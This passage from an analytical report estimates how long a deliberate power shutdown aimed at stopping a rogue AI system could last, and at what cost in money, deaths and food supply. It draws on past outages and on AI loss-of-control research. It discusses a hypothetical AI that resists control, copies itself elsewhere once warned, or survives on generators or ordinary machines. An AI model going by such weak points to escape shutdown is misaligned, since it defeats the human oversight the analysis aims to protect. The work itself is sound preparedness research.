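Californians who lost power could complain to a regulator and vote out the governor. The shutoffs also protected them, since the fires would have started near their homes. Everyone involved wanted the power back as soon as the wind dropped, and the harm to customers was a reason to keep each shutoff short.

Israel used the power cut in Gaza to put pressure on Hamas, so the harm was part of the purpose. Gazans could not vote in Israel, and Tigrayans, though Ethiopian citizens, could not hold the federal government to account either. The length of each cut therefore depended on the course of a war, and both lasted many months.

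A shutdown to stop an AI system would resemble California's in that a government would be cutting off its own citizens and offices. But the government would have no forecast of when the danger would pass, so the shutdown might last as long as the wartime cuts. None of these three cases was both self-imposed and that long. The public in California accepted outages of a few days in part of the state, but that is little evidence of whether people would accept a national outage with no end date.

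### Why AI researchers discuss a shutdown

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contains the most explicit proposal for stopping an AI system by cutting off its electricity. The paper covers incidents in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly.

The paper distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases where a system deliberately resists control. For accidents, it mainly recommends automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset. Power grids already have similar safeguards, including protective relays and automatic load shedding. For a system that resists control, Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy.

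| Class | How serious the incident is | Measures against a system that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too minor to justify restricting infrastructure | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system, affecting one data centre at most |
| 1 | Serious enough to restrict infrastructure | Shutting down or dividing networks, and cutting off computing power |
| 2 | Serious enough for an emergency shutdown over a wide area | Shutting down electricity and industrial production |

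Power is at the top of the ladder because losing it would do the most damage. Gruetzemacher expects that a Class 2 shutdown would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, probably affecting billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. The paper therefore proposes reserving it for cases in which people are about to lose control of their future, and requiring very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

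Each measure would also have to last until people had confirmed that the threat was gone, because restoring power earlier could bring the danger back. No one could therefore set the length of a shutdown in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests shortening it by restoring power while keeping computer networks disconnected.

Vermeer assessed three ways to fight a rogue AI, which were an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and AI tools built for the purpose. The United States might be able to use any of them worldwide and on its own. The pulse would be by far the most destructive. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions in space, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. Vermeer warned that the remedy could do more harm than the rogue AI,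 and concluded that none of the three options was likely to be reliable.

An ordered shutdown has a big advantage over a pulse, because it leaves the equipment intact and operators can reverse it. But neither paper estimates how many people a shutdown of a given length would kill. The field is small and has barely begun to study the question, and the two papers are not fully independent, since Gruetzemacher was a reviewer of Vermeer's.

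### Would a government ever order one?

The case for preparing a shutdown is that it might prevent something worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown would kill one person in a hundred and have a 50 percent chance of stopping an AI system that would otherwise kill everyone. On average, it would then save more lives than it took if there were more than a 2 percent chance that the threat was real.

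Gruetzemacher also argues that the threat of a shutdown could be a deterrent. An AI system that could plan ahead might be less likely to try to take control if it expected people to respond by cutting the power. This works only if the threat is credible, and Gruetzemacher accepts that governments may be unwilling to carry it out if they expect the shutdown to cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes making shutdowns less harmful, with food reserves, better medical supply chains and backup power. These would also help in storms and wars, so much of the money would be well spent even if nobody ever ordered a shutdown.

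The case against cutting power is that leaders would not give the order in time, or at all. In the example above, few leaders would act at a 2 percent chance, because they would be causing mass deaths over what was 98 percent likely to be a false alarm. Waiting for strong evidence would be more defensible, but Gruetzemacher doubts that such evidence would arrive quickly.

Governments have not agreed on what evidence would be enough, either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, which RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible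 responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and they wanted a detailed plan before any such crisis.

A government could make the threat more credible by having the shutdown trigger automatically. Gruetzemacher mostly advises against automatic power shutdowns because a false alarm would be so destructive, but says one might make sense if the threshold were extreme and people could no longer act themselves.

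California's experience partly supports both sides. It shows that companies will cut off millions of their own customers to prevent a disaster, and that a government will let them continue despite public anger. But the companies began shutoffs on that scale only after fires had killed many people, and they could point to a weather forecast to justify them. Leaders facing an AI system might have neither a past disaster nor an agreed way to measure the danger. A threat to shut down a national grid indefinitely is hard to believe today, but a threat to do so for a few days, with power kept on for hospitals and waterworks, is considerably more believable.

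### Disconnecting data centres alone

A narrower option is to cut power only to the data centres where large AI systems run. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) wrote in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that this would be fairly straightforward technically if the AI were confined to those data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. They mention shutting down parts of the grid only as an idea for further research. Vermeer also thought that cutting power to a cluster of data centres, or to one region, would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when authorities knew where the target was.

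Utilities can cut power to large data centres without darkening homes, because the centres usually have their own substations or dedicated lines. The grid can cope with losing a good deal of this demand at once. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia, together using 1,500 megawatts, dropped off the grid within seconds after a fault on a power line. Voltage and frequency rose, but operators brought them under control. A planned disconnection would be safer because utilities could do it in stages.

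Cutting power to data centres would still do a lot of damage, because the same buildings often run services for banks, hospitals and shops, and many also carry internet traffic. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. The estimate is old and probably too high, but cutting off that one county would clearly disrupt services far beyond it. Authorities could reduce the damage by disconnecting only the buildings that house advanced AI chips, if they knew which ones they were.

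Barnett and colleagues therefore want governments to track shipments of AI chips, inspect data centres and concentrate the most powerful computers in a small number of registered sites. They judge that tracking and inspections need no new technology. A government could disconnect only the data centres on its own territory, so it would need agreements with other countries before a crisis. But if only data centres lost power, water pumps, heating and dialysis clinics would keep running, so a government could sustain the shutdown for much longer than a nationwide blackout.

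## How long a deliberate shutdown could last

No government has deliberately cut power to a whole country for days, so any estimate of how long such a shutdown could last has to rely on unintended outages, what engineers know about reserves, and rough arithmetic.

A shutdown aimed at an AI system also has a minimum useful length, because large data centres often have generators with fuel for one or two days. These centres would keep running long after homes and most phone masts had lost power. Officials would have to switch off the generators as well, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to empty.

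### When a shutdown becomes intolerable

A government would have to end a shutdown if the shutdown did more harm than the danger it averted, if people stopped complying, or if operators were about to lose the ability to restart the grid safely.

How much harm is acceptable depends on how likely and how bad the danger is. The decision to continue should depend on whether another day would save more people than it killed, not on how many deaths the shutdown has already caused. Suppose that another day would kill 100 people in a country of ten million, and the danger is that the AI system will kill everyone there. The extra day is justified if it lowers the chance of that outcome by more than 1 in 100,000. On this reasoning, leaders could justify months of shutdown if they were convinced of the threat, but not even an afternoon if they thought the AI system was only stealing money. The probability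 would be a guess, so this limit is hard to apply.

People could stop complying much sooner. Control room staff, police, mayors and the owners of private generators would all have to follow the order, and many of them would have families at home without water. An engineer who disagreed could reconnect a circuit. There seems to be no research on how long people would obey, and the evidence from past outages is mixed. Mass looting began in Maracaibo after two days. Within a week of the first big shutoff of 2019, California's regulator was demanding much faster restoration. Ukrainians have put up with power cuts for years, but they can see who is attacking them. A government fighting an AI system would have to explain a threat they couldn't see to people whose phones didn't work.

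Batteries, fuel and staff would limit how long a grid could stay shut down and still be restarted, whether or not anyone agreed about the threat.

### What an ordered shutdown would change

| | Puerto Rico | Venezuela | Ukraine | Ordered national shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Storm wrecked lines and poles | Mostly intact at first | Under repeated attack | Intact |
| Warning | Several days, from forecasts | None | Weeks of worsening cuts | Little, if secrecy matters |
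| Outside help | Large, from the US mainland | Little | Power, equipment and money from Europe | Possible, if neighbours have power |
| Season | Warm | Hot | Hardest cuts in winter | Any |
| Power for priority users | Mostly from generators | Very little in the first days | Usually within a day | The government decides |

The biggest advantage of a deliberate shutdown is that it leaves equipment intact. In Puerto Rico, repairing the grid took far longer than restarting it. But failed restarts could still damage equipment, as they did in Venezuela.

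A day's notice would let people fill baths and fuel tanks, hospitals send home patients who were well enough, and factories shut down safely. But a public announcement might also alert the AI system, which could copy itself elsewhere before the power went off. A government might therefore give no notice, which would make the first two days much more dangerous.

How long a deliberate shutdown could last would also depend on the season, which a society could not choose. In hard frost, a city with district heating has only hours before crews must start draining pipes, as Kyiv's did in January 2026. A shutdown during a mild spring week would be far easier to endure.

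### A total cut, from hours to months

Suppose a government cut off everyone in a country, including hospitals and waterworks, and left them to their own reserves.

Medical equipment at home would be the first critical problem, as oxygen machines ran down their batteries within hours. Ambulances could take some patients to hospitals with generators, but only while the phones still worked.

Substations have batteries too, which power the protective relays and the mechanisms that open and close the switches. Utilities commonly size them to last about eight hours, though practice varies. Once the batteries are flat, control rooms can no longer operate the switches remotely, and a fault on a line without working relays could burn out a transformer. Crews would have to take a generator to each substation and recharge its batteries before reconnecting it, and the United States has tens of thousands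 of substations.

Operators could avoid much of this by disconnecting customers but keeping a few hydropower plants, the main lines and the supplies to the substations running. They would have to control the voltage carefully because the lines would be so lightly loaded. To end the shutdown, they would then reconnect customers in blocks, without a black start.

Water would be the first critical problem over the following days. Storage and generators at the waterworks might maintain supply for two to four days, but for less time in districts that rely directly on pumps. Sewage would start to overflow at about the same time. By then, dialysis patients would have missed one or two sessions, and shops would be running out of food.

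Restarting a completely dead grid would also be harder by then. Crump describes how the failures prolong one another. Power plants have trouble buying fuel because banks and energy markets are closed, coal trains stop because the railway signals are dead, and jammed roads keep workers from the sites that need them. Workers who do arrive may not know the right settings for equipment that computers normally control.

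After a week or two, diesel would be the critical shortage. Hospitals, waterworks, food warehouses, telephone exchanges and the crews restarting the grid would all need it. A country with large reserves could still run short where diesel was needed most, as Puerto Rico did within days.

After a month or more, food would become the main problem, even in places that had kept water and diesel flowing, because harvests, refrigeration and fertiliser plants all depend on electricity. Drug factories need it too. Insulin usually keeps for about four weeks without a refrigerator, so even patients who started with a good stock would be running out. Idle power plants also deteriorate, because moisture gets into generators that staff can't keep warm and dry.

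### Keeping nuclear fuel cool

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. The heat is about 6 percent of full power at first and falls to around half a percent after a day, which is still many megawatts in a large reactor. If pumps don't remove this heat, the fuel can melt. Used fuel in storage pools needs cooling too, though it warms up more slowly.

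The best evidence on how long a nuclear plant can go without grid power comes from Zaporizhzhia, in Russian-occupied Ukraine. Fighting damaged its last working power line on 23 September 2025, and diesel generators supplied the whole site for the next 30 days. It was the plant's tenth complete loss of outside power during the war and by far the longest, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Before technicians could replace several broken cables, the IAEA had to arrange a local ceasefire and specialists had to clear mines.

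UN News' *Ukraine* (2025) reported that about a week into the outage, eight generators were running, nine were on standby and three were under maintenance. Staff rotated the generators so that they could service the idle ones. The plant said it had fuel for more than ten days, so it probably needed deliveries to get through the month.

Diesel deliveries later became the weak point at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. After the plant lost its only power line again on 20 August 2026, it had about ten days of diesel on site, the minimum that regulations allow, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Military activity had delayed a delivery due in May. The IAEA warned that the plant could lose all power within about ten days unless it got more fuel or its line back, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026). Lorries brought several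 dozen tonnes of diesel from nearby stores.

By 25 November 2026, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant was on generators for the 28th time. Staff saved fuel by turning off the site's heating and stopping all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). They kept cooling the fuel pools of two units and planned to restart other pumps periodically as the water warmed.

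They could do this only because the reactors had been shut down for more than four years and gave off little heat. In a national shutdown, many reactors would stop on the same day with far hotter fuel. US plants typically store about a week's diesel for their emergency generators, so in a total cut they would have to compete with hospitals and waterworks for more from the second week. Planners could largely remove this danger by keeping a live power line to each plant, since cooling takes only a small fraction of the power the plant normally produces. A government that cut those lines as well would risk a nuclear accident within weeks.

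### What a day without power would cost

Economists often price outages with the value of lost load, an estimate of what one undelivered kilowatt-hour costs the people who needed it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses $10 to $15 per kilowatt-hour, around a hundred times what American customers pay for electricity. That figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Gibbons and Sergici for outages of 8 to 16 hours.

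US customers bought 3,874 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or about 10.6 billion a day. At $10 to $15 per kilowatt-hour lost, a day without any electricity would cost $106 billion to $159 billion. The country's economic output in 2024 was $29.18 trillion, or about $80 billion a day, so a one-day blackout would cost 1.3 to 2 times what the economy produces in a day.

This is possible because output leaves out spoiled food, damaged equipment and the time people spend coping. But multiplying the measure by 30 or 90 days is misleading. A freezer full of meat spoils only once, and businesses adapt by buying generators or moving work to the hours when they have power, so later days cost less than the multiplication implies.

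Other effects make later days much more expensive. A customer who loses power for 12 hours can still phone a relative, drink from the tap and go to hospital, so the cost of a short outage is almost no help in estimating the cost of a day when none of that is possible. An average price also assigns every kilowatt-hour the same value, although one that runs a water pump is worth far more than one that lights an empty office.

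Puerto Rico provides a rough check on the method. NASA counted 3.9 billion customer-hours without power. If the average customer normally used about 1.3 kilowatts, which is plausible given the island's peak demand, roughly 5 billion kilowatt-hours went undelivered. At $10 to $15 per kilowatt-hour, the loss would be $50 billion to $80 billion, more than half of the island's annual output. Output actually fell by about $3 billion. Even allowing for losses not included in output, the size of this gap suggests that the method exaggerates the economic cost of a long outage.

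Stix and colleagues applied the same prices to a scenario in which malfunctioning AI systems cause blackouts across the United States and the European Union. They assumed that 5 to 15 percent of demand would go unmet for three months:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Undelivered electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) | 82 | 246 |
| Value per kilowatt-hour | $10 | $15 |
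| Cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* prints the low estimate as $0.82 billion, but the multiplication gives $0.82 trillion. The midpoint, $2.26 trillion, is nearly a fifth of what the two economies produce in three months. Ukraine's output fell by less than a tenth in the autumn of 2022, when the average household had no power for about ten hours a day. A shortage of 5 to 15 percent would be much milder, so the estimate is probably too high. The estimate also covers blackouts that AI systems cause, whereas an ordered cut could protect the most valuable uses of electricity.

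Stix and colleagues considered a different scenario, in which an AI system paralyses US infrastructure. They scaled up the damage from Hurricane Maria to the size of the US economy and got an upper bound of $25.4 trillion, which includes storm damage that a deliberate shutdown would not cause.

### How many people would die

The death toll from Maria allows a similar calculation. Puerto Rico had 3.3 million people and, by the official estimate, 2,975 excess deaths, and the average household went 84 days without electricity:

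2,975 ÷ (3,300,000 × 84) ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100,000 people per day without power

For ten million people, that is about 107 extra deaths a day, 750 a week or 3,200 in 30 days. Around 250 out of every ten million Americans normally die each day, so the increase is more than 40 percent.

The deaths in this calculation run to the end of February 2018, but the 84 days without power are counted only to 31 December 2017. NASA's figure for customer-hours without power works out at about 108 days per customer, which would lower the daily death rate. The death toll is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 2,000 to 3,500. Dividing the lowest toll by the longer outage, and the highest toll by the shorter one, gives a range of 55 to 125 deaths a day for ten million people.

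The rate may be too high for a deliberate shutdown because it includes deaths from wind, floods, blocked roads and damaged hospitals. But it may also be too low, because the mainland sent fuel, food and line crews, and many sick people flew to places with electricity. Puerto Rico's hospitals also got generators and were reconnected early, which would not happen in a total cut.

The estimate for Texas in February 2021 is similar. At least 210 of the 4.5 million people who lost power died. If everyone affected had been without power for three days, the rate would be about 1.6 deaths per 100,000 people per day, in freezing weather. At the Puerto Rican rate, more than a thousand people would have died in Venezuela's first blackout of 2019, but only a few dozen deaths are on record. Most deaths there may have gone unrecorded, or the first days of an outage may kill fewer people than later ones.

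Neither comparison is much of a guide to a long total cut, because in all these places some patients could still get treatment. In the United States about one person in 600 is on dialysis, or nearly 17,000 in a population of ten million. Most would die within a few weeks if the clinics ran out of fuel and water. Those deaths alone would be five times the 30-day toll calculated from the Puerto Rican rate.

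A month without any grid power would probably kill at least 20,000 people in every ten million, or one in 500, if dialysis stopped completely. The toll could be many times higher if people had to drink untreated water or could not get food. There is no good way to calculate an upper limit, since no modern society has gone through such an outage.

### A cut that spares water and hospitals

A government could do much less harm by keeping power on for waterworks, sewage plants, hospitals, dialysis clinics, telephone exchanges and heating, and giving every home a few hours of electricity a day. In the United States this might take 10 to 20 percent of the usual electricity, depending on how heavily people used it during those hours.

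The first few kilowatt-hours are worth much more to a household than the rest. In a 2018 survey, 483 residents of the northeastern United States imagined a ten-day blackout in very cold weather. On average, they would pay $43 to $60 a day for a limited supply of electricity, enough to run a refrigerator, a freezer, a few lights and the pump or blower of a furnace at the same time. That is $1.70 to $2.30 per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times the normal price. They would pay another $19 to $28 a day to keep the police, fire stations, water, sewage treatment and important traffic lights running.

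For about 130 million US households, this adds up to between $8 billion and $11 billion a day. The survey was about a round-the-clock supply. Four hours a day would be worth less, but probably more than a sixth as much, because people would save their most important tasks for those hours.

These amounts may be somewhat high, since people in surveys tend to promise about 20 percent more than they really pay. But they may be much too low for a real emergency. Respondents were told that there was no serious risk of death, because the authorities would evacuate the seriously ill and hand out essential goods. Ability to pay also distorts the result. The poorest households offered less than the richest for their own supply, but nearly six times as large a share of their income.

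Keeping power on for homes and public services would not protect most jobs. If an American shutdown spared priority users but closed most offices and factories, the loss of output would probably fall between Ukraine's in autumn 2022 and Venezuela's in its first blackout. The loss might be between a tenth and half of normal output, or $8 billion to $40 billion a day.

Deaths should be far fewer than in a total cut. The 1998 Quebec ice storm gives a rough lower estimate. It killed about 30 people in Canada and cut power to more than three million in Quebec. If those outages lasted a week on average, the death rate was around 0.14 per 100,000 per day, counting only deaths that officials linked to the storm. With Quebec as the lower end and Puerto Rico as the upper, a 30-day shutdown would kill between 400 and 3,200 people in every ten million, assuming the protected sites keep their power.

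### A worldwide shutdown

An AI system with copies in many countries could survive a national power shutdown. A worldwide shutdown would leave no unaffected neighbours to send food, fuel and crews, as they did in every earlier case, and it would affect the world's harvests.

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how crop yields would change if a catastrophe destroyed electrical infrastructure worldwide. They examined corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. They used global farming maps to relate yields to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they reduced the inputs to what farmers might have without a grid and calculated the new yields.

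In the first year, farmers have no electric pumps for irrigation and only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. They can still use tractors, because the world's diesel stocks would cover roughly a year of farming. From the second year, the stocks are gone and farmers rely on draught animals and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
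| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

North America and Oceania would be hit hardest, losing almost half of their yields once stocks ran out. Africa would lose about a quarter, because many of its farmers already use few machines or chemicals. Yield losses could reach 75 percent in some places. Trade would also shrink, and modelling suggests that most countries would lose a quarter to half of their food imports.

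The estimates have clear weaknesses. Farms that use little fertiliser today may also have poorer seed or less money, so comparing them with richer farms does not isolate the effect of fertiliser. The model also gives higher rice yields without pesticides, which is hard to believe. Moersdorf and colleagues could not include the loss of improved seed, so their estimated losses are probably too small. They also assumed that enough transport would survive to bring supplies to farms and food to people.

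That last assumption matters most. A world that grew half as much grain could still feed many people, particularly if it stopped feeding corn and soybeans to livestock. The crop losses alone are far too small to support the claim that nine in ten Americans would die. But cities have food for only a few days, and people could starve even after a good harvest if nobody could mill, move or sell it.

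A shutdown of a few weeks would also do much less damage to crops than the catastrophe in the model. Fertiliser factories that stopped for a month would lose about a twelfth of their yearly production, compared with nine tenths in the model. But timing could matter a lot. In the model, corn yields about 40 percent less without irrigation, so a month without pumps in a dry growing season could ruin crops in some regions.

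### How long each kind could last

Nobody has tested any of these shutdowns, and the lengths in the table are rough judgements. They assume a reasonably capable government and a public that believes at least part of the explanation.

| Shutdown | Plausible length | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| One country, everyone cut off, mild weather | 2 to 4 days | Lack of water, then refusal to comply |
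| One country, everyone cut off, hard frost | Less than 2 days | Freezing homes and pipes |
| One country, with power for priority users and a few hours a day for homes | 3 weeks to 3 months | Lost income and falling public support |
| Worldwide, everyone cut off | 2 to 3 days | Lack of water, with nobody able to send help |
| Worldwide, with the same protected uses | 2 to 6 weeks | Shortages of food, medicine and spare parts |

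In a total power cut, data centres could run for one or two days on their own fuel, and many cities would be short of water after two to four. Unless officials found and stopped the data centres' generators, the shutdown might begin to work only a day or two before it had to end. In a hard frost, it might have to end before the data centres ran out of fuel.

The upper figure of three months for a partial shutdown comes mainly from Ukraine, where people lived with cuts of about ten hours a day from October to the end of December 2022. They had imports, foreign aid and an enemy to blame, and most businesses had electricity for part of the day. Without those advantages, three weeks may be more realistic. A worldwide shutdown would be shorter because no country could make up for another's shortages, although countries with large food stocks and plenty of hydropower might hold out longer.

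Sparing homes and hospitals would also leave some computers running. An AI system that needed thousands of specialised chips could do little with a few hours of household power, but one that could run on ordinary machines might survive. The government would then have to keep networks disconnected too, and hospitals, waterworks and power companies would need to work without the internet throughout the shutdown.
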